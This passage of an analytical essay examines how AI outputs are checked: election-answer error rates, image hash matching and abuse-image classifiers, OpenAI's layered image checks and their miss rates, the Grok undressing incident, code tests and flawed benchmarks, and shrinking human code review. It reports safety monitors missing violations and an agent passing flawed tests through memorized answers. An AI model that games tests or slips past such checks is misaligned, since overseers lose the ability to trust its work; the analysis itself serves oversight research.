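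Other tests have produced very different rates, partly because they count different things as failures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer need not contain an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots had a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. In Gardner's data, 5.1% of answers to election questions of all kinds contained a clear factual error.

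A provider would have to sample real conversations to learn how often users receive wrong answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That 0.002% is at most about five conversations in the sample, so the true rate could easily be a third as high or twice as high. The share about elections or voting had passed 5% by Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If voting questions became ten times as common and Claude answered them just as accurately, wrong voting answers would also make up ten times as large a share of all replies.

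### What a provider can promise about text

A provider can measure how often a defined error occurs, such as a wrong voting deadline, and limit its average rate. Reviewers can check each answer against the official rules, and the provider can use their verdicts to calibrate a filter. The provider would have to recalibrate the filter often before an election, because deadlines pass and the questions change.

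A similar promise about replies to people in distress would mean much less. If two clinicians judged the same 1,000 replies, and these were as difficult as those in OpenAI's study, they would probably disagree on 230 to 290, so they could not settle whether 1% or 5% were inadequate. A provider could choose a narrower rule, such as requiring ChatGPT to give a crisis line whenever a user describes a plan for suicide. Reviewers would agree more often on whether a reply followed that rule, but a reply could follow it and still be bad.

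## Images: matching known files and judging new ones

Reviewers sometimes don't need to judge an image because somebody has already judged it. Platforms keep a list of fingerprints of pictures that people have found illegal, and a program compares each upload with that list. This works well for copies, but a newly generated picture is not on any list.

### Recognizing known images

An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so anyone could avoid a match by resizing the picture. Platforms therefore use a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly brightens an image. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, shrinks the picture, ignores color, measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for those below.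 Two unrelated pictures differ in about half of the 256 digits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in only ten, which a program can safely treat as a match. However, a heavy crop can change the code enough to avoid a match.

Hash matching is mainly used against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries. Someone at a clearinghouse such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, confirms an image once and adds its hash to a list that platforms can use without holding the image. As in catalog review, one human judgment covers every later copy, so reviewers don't have to see the image again. But an innocent picture listed by mistake is also blocked wherever it appears.

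### Judging images that match nothing

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that newly created material can't match an existing hash. An image generator normally makes a different picture each time it gets the same request, so blocking one picture's hash would not block the next. Once a person or an automated system has recognized a generated picture, its hash can help catch copies that circulate, and NCMEC keeps a list of AI-generated abuse images for this purpose.

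New images have to be judged by classifiers, which make many more errors than a lookup. Fewer than five classifiers for new abuse images are commercially available, according to Tech Policy Press, and until recently their makers published little about their accuracy. In November 2026, OpenAI released one free to vetted organizations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. By that estimate, an image flagged by the new tool is about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive as one flagged by the existing tool.

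At fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The figure won't necessarily be the same at other services, because a smaller share of flags is correct where abuse images are rarer.

OpenAI also published results by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. An overall figure could easily hide this gap. If a tenth of the images were tagged as Black, and the classifier missed 39% of those and 12% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be under 15%. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better.

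### The request, the unfinished image and the finished one

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks at several points. Classifiers screen the request and block it if it seems to break the rules. A reasoning model that can process pictures then checks the text and any uploaded images that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. For the next version, OpenAI began analyzing uploaded pictures and requests together. The instruction "take off the jacket and shirt" is harmless when the subject is a shop dummy, but it may be harmful when paired with an otherwise harmless photograph of a colleague at the beach.

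A provider can also check a picture while it is forming. Many image generators start with random noise and remove it over dozens of steps, so stopping a bad picture halfway would save about half the computing. But a half-finished picture is blurred all over, which makes it harder to judge than an unfinished text reply, whose first sentence is already final. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Reasoner performed "dynamic, step-wise evaluations" of images and of videos from its Sora 2 generator, and blocked unsafe ones in real time. It did not explain what counted as a step or how often the early evaluations were wrong.

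Delaying an image until it has been checked inconveniences users less than delaying text, because few people can use a partial image. The faster version of OpenAI's latest image generator takes at least six seconds, so a check that takes a fifth of a second adds about 3% to the wait. As with text, there are too many images for people to review each one before delivery. OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, or about 570 million a day, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

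Video takes longer to check because one clip contains hundreds of frames. If a guard checks only one frame per second to save compute, it can miss something that appears for half a second.

### What OpenAI's checks catch and miss

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote requests designed to produce violations, generated the pictures, and identified which ones each check would have stopped. In "thinking" mode, the system reasons and can search the web before generating a picture.

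| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The miss rate was three times as high in thinking mode, but the share of all images that were violations and got through was almost the same, at 0.84% compared with 0.87%. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into a safe picture, so it produced fewer violations, but the remaining ones were evidently harder to detect.

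The request check is the weaker of the two, but worth keeping because it makes different mistakes. If the two checks erred independently, 2.9% of violations would get past both in standard mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures are only slightly higher.

A language model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it counted as a violation. Repeating the judgment reduces random errors, but if the model misunderstands a kind of picture, it will probably misjudge it all ten times. The table leaves out any violation that both the model and the checks missed, so the true miss rates may be higher. OpenAI doesn't report how many acceptable pictures its checks block, and the test requests would have been a poor guide to that because they were meant to elicit violations.

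OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a similar test of two newer generators, Sunburst and Flare. With Sunburst, 1.09% of the adversarial requests led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The rate was 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0 on the same requests. None of these differences was statistically significant. Images 2.0 had a rate of only 0.87% in its own earlier test, so comparing rates from different sets of requests can mislead.

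The results by category are more informative. OpenAI gives only percentages, but those for Sunburst fit 1 miss among 173 violating sexual pictures (0.6%) and 7 among 32 in the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing (22%). If some of the blocked pictures were acceptable, the miss rates were higher. The difference between the categories is roughly what one would expect, since nudity is visible in a picture, but a drawing of a lock mechanism could be for a locksmith or a burglar. Sunburst let no extremist pictures through, but the percentages fit a set of only 39 requests, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%.

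### A guard that doesn't reason

OpenAI's image monitor reasons before it gives a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tests whether this reasoning is worth the time, using a guard called ResponseGuard. ResponseGuard judges a chatbot's written answers to requests that may include a picture. It does not review generated images, but some of the tests involve judging whether a picture is itself harmful, so they give some idea of how well such guards recognize harmful pictures.

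ResponseGuard converts the request, the answer and the picture into a single list of numbers, compares it with learned patterns for safe and harmful cases, and outputs a probability. It took a median of 68 milliseconds, plus 88 if there was a picture. A reasoning guard of similar size wrote about 238 tokens before each verdict and took 10.1 seconds, or 150 times as long. ResponseGuard was slightly more accurate on harmful answers, with an F1 score of 77.3 compared with 76.6, but less accurate on harmful pictures, at 65.5 compared with 70.9.

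The fast guard seems to flag too many images. Its precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, so about one image flag in three was wrong, while recall fell only from 87.1% to 81.9%. Part of the drop in precision could come from the test sets, since precision also depends on the share of items that are harmful.

The reasoning guard had trouble with pictures as well. When it reached its verdict, it gave the picture about 6% of its attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input), while an even spread would have given it 47%. When Na made it write out its reasoning again, only 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed, compared with 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Na suspects that the bottleneck in both guards is the component that turns a picture into numbers, which neither design retrained, but did not test this directly. Low attention does not prove that a model ignores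 the picture, and a larger monitor such as OpenAI's may use pictures better.

Reasoning also made the guard harder to calibrate. Nearly all its scores were 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores were graded. When it abstained on the half of cases with the least certain scores, its error rate on the remaining images fell from 20.1% to 8.4%.

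### An outside audit of Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly as replies, so outsiders could sample them without the company's help. They could not do this with images made in private ChatGPT conversations.

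The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X from December 29 to January 8, and judged them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualized, and that 101 of those were probably of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones, so the Center estimated that Grok had posted 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that were probably of children.

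The precise totals suggest more certainty than a sample can give. These are the 95% intervals for sampling error alone:

| | Share of sample | Estimated total | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sexualized images | 65.0% | 3.00 million | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualized images of children | 0.5% | 23,300 | 19,000 to 28,400 |

For the first row, 1,000 images would have been enough to estimate the share to within three percentage points. The second row needed the large sample because 1,000 images would have included only about five of children.

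Errors by the judge add much more uncertainty than sampling does. The Center reported an F1 score of 95% for its AI judge on photorealistic sexualized images. The true count equals the number flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall, so false alarms and misses cancel if precision and recall are equal. But an F1 of 95% could also come from perfect recall and 90.5% precision, which would put the true total at 2.7 million, or from perfect precision and 90.5% recall, which would put it at 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the sampling interval. For the images of children, a judge that wrongly counted only 1 image in 1,000 would account for 20 of the 101, unless a person caught the mistakes.

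The definition matters at least as much. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, checked some of the results by hand, and estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with the Center's 273,000 a day for men, women and children. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. This is four times the Center's figure for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

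The Center did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so the 3 million may include pictures that people made of themselves or of people who don't exist. The figures also exclude anything made in Grok's separate app or on its website.

In early January, a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). An X spokesperson told TechSpot that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, X limited image editing to paying users, but Futurism reports that those users could still undress people in images. On January 14, X banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing and blocked such images where they are illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated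 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate app was still undressing people after that. The sample ended before these restrictions, so it cannot show how well they worked.

### What a provider can promise about images

A provider can calibrate a filter for a category that people can recognize by looking, such as visible nudity. At ten seconds per picture and $20 an hour, each judgment costs about 5.6 cents. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 judgments, costing about $560, if the filter released no failures among them. The limit would hold on average for requests similar to those used in the calibration. It would not have held on X, where a new editing feature and a fashion among users changed the requests within days.

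Most providers cannot build a calibration set for child sexual abuse material, the most serious category, because possessing the images is a crime. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with NCMEC. Other providers have to rely on error rates that another organization measured on its own data.

Consent is a different kind of problem because a picture doesn't show whether its subject agreed to it. Suppose users make 1,000 swimsuit pictures from photographs, 300 of them without the subject's consent, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A filter that blocks 90% of the 300 will, on average, also block 90% of the other 700. More computing power or a better classifier would not change this.

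Whether an image shows a real person or copies earlier work also depends on facts outside the image, but the provider can look some of them up. A program needs reference pictures of a real person to recognize their face. These exist for politicians and film stars, but the provider wouldn't have them for most people unless it collected everyone's face. To detect copying, the program needs the earlier picture. A perceptual hash can find a near-duplicate in a stock-image library, but it can't detect a redrawn character or show whether the user has a license.

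A provider can record in an image where it came from, but no watermark can record whether the person shown consented. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its images and adds Google's invisible SynthID watermark so that a program can later recognize them as generated.

The practical alternative is to replace the question about consent with one a reviewer can answer. X's January rule did this by banning edits that put any real person in revealing clothing, whether or not the person agreed. A provider could calibrate a filter for such a rule on edited photographs, where it can compare the result with the original. But the rule also stops adults from making such pictures of themselves, and a picture generated from a written description may still resemble someone the provider has never heard of.

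## Code: tests, proofs and the limits of human review

A reviewer can't tell from a picture whether its subject agreed to it, but can find out a great deal about a program by running it. A test suite can compare the program's results with the right answers, and a proof can sometimes show that they are right for every possible input. For a precisely stated property, the judge can therefore be exact, and each use costs almost nothing. Code also usually leaves time for review, because a programmer can wait an hour before adding a change to a product. (An app that ran newly generated code at once would leave no such gap, and Apple blocks apps that do.)

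### One function, five checks

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill, in cents, and a model writes this in Python:

```python
def split_bill(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    share = round(total / people)
    return [share] * people
```

The labels declare that the function takes two whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. A type checker checks that the code fits these declarations. It would reject a call that passed the words "thirty dollars" as the total, but accept a function that returned a list of zeros.

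A unit test runs the function on a chosen input and checks the result. When three people split 3,000 cents, the function should return 1,000 each, and it does. The passing test rules out an error only for that one bill.

Random tests try thousands of inputs. Nobody has worked out the right answers for these, so the tests check a general property, for instance that the shares add up to the total. They soon find that three people splitting 1,000 cents pay 333 each, which leaves the restaurant a cent short. With one to ten diners, only about 29% of random bills divide evenly, so this fault appears almost immediately. The model then replaces the last two lines:

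```python
    share, extra = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (people - extra)
```

Now the function divides the bill, finds how many cents are left over, and charges that many people one cent more. If it passes 10,000 random tests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs drawn the same way. But if a fault affected only one total out of a million, 10,000 tests would miss it 99% of the time.

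Static analysis looks for dangerous patterns without running the code. Here it could warn that `people` might be zero, which would crash the program. Tests with one to ten diners never try that case. No program can answer such questions correctly for every program, so an analyzer that always gives an answer must sometimes miss a fault or raise a false alarm. This warning is a false alarm if the rest of the app never calls the function with zero diners.

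A formal proof covers every input at once. Let *T* be the total, *n* the number of people (at least one), *q* the basic share and *r* the cents left over, so that *T* = *nq* + *r*. Then *r* people pay *q* + 1 and the other *n* − *r* pay *q*, which comes to

*r*(*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*q* = *nq* + *r* = *T*.

The shares therefore always add up, as long as Python divides whole numbers correctly. For longer programs, people use proof checkers such as Lean, which verify each step by machine.

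The proof covers only the stated property, though. A function that charged the first diner the whole bill and everyone else nothing would satisfy it too. The programmer could add a requirement that no two shares differ by more than a cent, which the repaired function also meets. Even then, no proof about this specification would reveal whether the user wanted a tip included, or wanted the person who ordered the wine to pay more.

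### Tests that reject correct code

Test suites, like other judges, can accept incorrect code and reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a description of a fault in a real Python project and grades the repair with tests hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%).

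The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share is higher if any of the others are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

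In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one repair to the program pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

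If no correct solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score without memorized answers would be 83.6%, and the best model had reached 80.9%. But a model that has memorized the answer can pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them included an unstated parameter that the tests required and that came from a later version of the software.

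OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and then withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human judgment found it in 4.1%. The best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one.

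Weak tests are a particular problem for coding agents, which are models that write, run and revise code by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its code until the tests pass has many chances to produce wrong code that passes them.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can also work correctly and still cause problems for a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter it. The research organization METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the SWE-bench projects to judge repairs by AI models alongside the original human ones. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that models with high benchmark scores often produce changes that maintainers would not accept.

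Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes a coding agent, built FrontierCode to measure this. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, setting out what a change must do before they would merge it into their project. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other change receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets, which can include readability and style. Tests check some criteria, and a language model checks others against the maintainers' written standards.

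The benchmark also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but not a misunderstanding that the agent has built into both its code and its tests.

One task asked for a new function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocking criterion.

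Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and leaves more for the agent to work out, such as whether a reported bug also occurs elsewhere in the code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at its launch in October, 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November, the best reported so far.

At least 49.1% of the model's changes must have met every blocking criterion, because no change can score more than 100%. If those changes scored 90% on average, the share would be about 55%. The score does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes, partly because the standard is stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the original changes had overlooked.

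### Human review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Within ten months, the number of proposed changes per developer had roughly doubled. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI tools, but can't tell how much of the rest came from AI.

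The total number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review:

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

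Given these shares and the growth in volume, about nine times as many changes as before received no human review. People commented on perhaps 1.7 times as many changes, but these were a much smaller share of the total. About half of all changes still got a human approval without comment.

Other companies and projects differ in how much human review they keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's instructions to its agents, which forbid any human review of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it probably came from a few very prolific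 contributors.

Reviewing an AI-written change may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds did not rise, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

### What reversals can reveal

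The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly at the company, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse. But it is a poor measure of how many defects reviewers missed, because programmers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and often they write another change to fix it instead.

Suppose a company used to merge 1,000 changes a month, of which ten had serious defects that reviewers missed. Programmers noticed and reversed five, a reversal rate of 0.5%. Now it merges 2,000, of which 30 have serious defects that reviewers miss, and programmers notice and reverse ten. The reversal rate is still 0.5%, but the number of undiscovered defects added each month has risen from five to 20. This could easily happen if people read less of the code, since they would miss more defects before and after merging.

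A stable rate can also hide growth in the number of reversals. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times. Reversals fell as a share of all changes, but users are affected by the number of faults. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, but the study's data can't separate repairs to old code from repairs to new AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that their quality measures miss defects, incidents and later maintenance problems.

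Auditing a sample of merged changes would be a better measure, especially if the company mixed in some known defects to learn how many its reviewers overlook.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI coding tools at several stages, from code changes to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete and two generations of AI agents together raised the number of recorded code changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

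The first and last of these figures are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software by themselves. Without those agents, recorded changes rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by treating each stage of production as a combination of AI-written material and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code *X* and human effort *H* start at 1 and count equally, output is

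(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. These figures assume equal weights, which is my simplification, but they show why writing code faster adds little output until the human stages speed up too.

Review is only one of those stages. People also have to test and polish the software and decide what to release. The study could not measure software quality directly. It found more new apps in the main app stores, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

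### Security flaws in generated code

Reversals are especially poor at revealing security flaws, because an insecure program can work as intended until somebody attacks it. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task asks for working software without mentioning security, and hidden tests check whether the result works and whether it is secure.

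Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1% of the tasks. Between 66% and 73% of its working programs were therefore insecure. The tasks presented each vulnerability in three ways, from filling in one function to building a whole project. The best model produced working code without the flaw in all three versions for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. These results show the limits of specifications on a large scale, because the insecure programs did what the request said, but the request was incomplete.

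The tasks concentrate on places where people have made mistakes before, so ordinary code should contain fewer flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% of the files contained at least one detectable weakness. The rate was highest for Python. The share of files with any flaw is probably higher, because the detection method could not recognize every kind.

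Veracode, which sells security tools, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that the best model passed 68% of its security tasks and more than half of the models passed only 50% to 53%. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven mostly older models on 500 requests each and found that, on average, 55.8% of the programs were vulnerable. The rate was 87% for requests involving integer arithmetic, where a typical mistake is to let a number grow too large for the space reserved for it. The study attributes 1,055 of its findings to Z3, a solver that can prove a flaw is real by finding an input that triggers it.

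Warning models about security vulnerabilities has helped less than one might expect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, describes a test in which most working programs were insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. SecurityBrief reports cases where the exact defence appeared in a model's planning notes but not in its code. A separate review step might catch such mistakes, since the model can evidently identify the right defence.

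How many flaws AI review would catch is much less certain. The AI tools at He and colleagues' company reviewed 84% of changes, but a tool can review every change and still miss most of the flaws. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. In the survey for *Level Up!*, developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up.

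### Exact checks on everything, experts on a sample

A company can compile, type-check, test and analyze every change, and block those that fail. In the cost equation for moderation, these checks keep the automatic cost low and leave fewer decisions to people. Experts can then review the changes where a mistake would do great harm, such as those to logins, payments or data deletion, and a random sample of the rest.

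Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, 500 of them in sensitive areas, and a thorough review takes an expert one hour at $100. Reviewing everything would cost $1 million a month. Reviewing the 500 sensitive changes and a random 300 of the other 9,500 would cost $80,000. If none of the 300 contains a serious defect, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 9,500 contain one. That could still mean almost 95 seriously defective changes, so the company might want a larger sample. But it would have a rough upper limit on how many it was missing.

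An expert's finding is easier to reuse in reviewing code than in reviewing text. When an expert finds a defect in code, a programmer can often write a test or an analyzer rule that recognizes it, then run that check on all 10,000 changes and on older code. One human judgment can therefore cover many programs, much as confirming one image covers all its later copies. A reviewer who finds a callous reply to someone in distress has no comparable way to search for similar replies.

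### When many programs share one flaw

Generated programs often fail in the same way. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by the vendor DryRun Security in which three agents each built two applications. The agents proposed 30 changes, 26 of which contained at least one vulnerability, and the pattern was the same in both applications.

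Such repetition makes failures dependent, which changes the risk even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose 10,000 companies each ask a model for a login page, and each page has a 1% chance of a certain flaw. If the failures are independent, about 100 pages will have the flaw, and almost certainly between 60 and 140. If instead there is a 1% chance that the model puts the flaw in every page and a 99% chance that it puts it in none, the average is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. If every page has the flaw, an attacker who works out how to break into one company can break into all of them.

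Dependence also weakens an audit that takes its sample in clusters. If reviewers examine *n* changes in groups of *m* from the same program, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a program, the sample is worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent changes. With 300 changes in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 55. A clean result would then rule out defect rates above about 5.5%, instead of 1%. Drawing individual changes at random from all programs avoids this loss, but it doesn't protect against a new version of the model with a new habit next month.

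Generating several versions of a program and taking a majority vote helps only to the extent that the versions make different mistakes. If three versions each give a wrong answer 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all three share the same flaw, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single version. Using a model to review its own code has a similar limit, since whatever led it to write a flaw may also lead it to miss it.

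## Reviewing the generator in place of its outputs

When one model writes the same flaw into thousands of programs, reviewing the model can make more sense than reviewing each program. Game and app stores have had to try something similar because some products keep generating new content after they are approved. The stores ask developers about the generator, prohibit some kinds of generation, and rely on complaints to catch much of the rest.

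### Steam's rules for live generation

Developers who sell games on Steam fill in a questionnaire before the review, and Valve's staff compare the answers with the game. Valve's *Content Survey* asks about two kinds of AI content. Pre-generated content is art, code or sound that the developer made with AI tools while building the game. As with any other content, Valve checks that it is neither illegal nor infringing and that it matches the game's marketing. Live-generated content is made by the game while somebody plays. It must meet the same rules, and the developer must also describe the guardrails that keep the AI from generating illegal material.

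Suppose a game has an innkeeper who talks to the player. If the studio generates 1,200 lines of dialogue in advance, Valve's reviewers can read any of them. But the reviewers can only read about the guardrails and try a few conversations if the innkeeper answers whatever the player types. Even if 30 test conversations were all harmless, the violation rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

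Players can report a game for illegal content or other problems. Valve assesses the reports before it acts, so one annoyed customer cannot get a game taken down. A report can help later players if the developer then fixes the guardrails.

To change the survey answers after approval, a developer must contact Steam Support, summarize what has changed and explain how a tester can reach the new content. This works for changes to the game itself. But a game with live generation often uses another company's model, and Valve's rules don't mention updates that company makes to the model without touching the game's files.

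Valve refuses to release games with live-generated "Adult Only" sexual content, citing the risks to customers and the legal risk. If the guardrails fail in an ordinary fantasy game, an innkeeper will probably say something rude or absurd, but in a sexual game the failure could produce an illegal image of a child.

### Apple and the apps that write apps

Replit and Vibecode are "vibe coding" apps, which use a model to write programs that users describe in ordinary language. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* relays a report by The Information that in early 2026 Apple was refusing updates to both apps unless they changed. Apple cited guideline 2.5.2, which prohibits apps from running downloaded code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app, including other apps". Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, if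 the user can view and edit all the source code. The rule is meant to stop apps from gaining features that no reviewer has seen.

Apple's developer license is a little looser. It permits downloaded code that does not change an app's primary purpose, and a developer could argue that Replit's primary purpose is making and running new programs.

Apple reportedly expected to approve Replit's update if Replit opened generated programs in an external browser instead of inside its own app, and Vibecode would probably get approval if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. The first condition seems to protect the review of Replit's app more than the user, who would get the same program either way. The second is harder to justify as a safety measure, because anyone who wanted to sell such software in the App Store would have to submit it for review anyway. But it would stop users from running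 the software on their own phones before it was reviewed.

Some developers suspected a commercial motive. Vibe coding apps compete with Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, and let people make software that never passes through the App Store. Replit also complained of lost business and partly blamed the block for its fall from first to third place among free developer tools. *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (iClarified, 2026) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a "total lie" and was willing to go to court. Apple replied that it has no rule against vibe coding as such.

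MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026) reports that Apple went further with an app called Anything by removing it from the store under the same guideline. According to a post by the app's developers, quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple had approved the app the year before, removed it on March 26, reinstated it, and removed it again a few days later. If that account is right, developers could not tell from the text of the guideline whether their app complied.

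Replit published its first update in four months on May 15. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither Apple nor Replit explained what had changed, so other developers learned little from the settlement.

### Duties for developers

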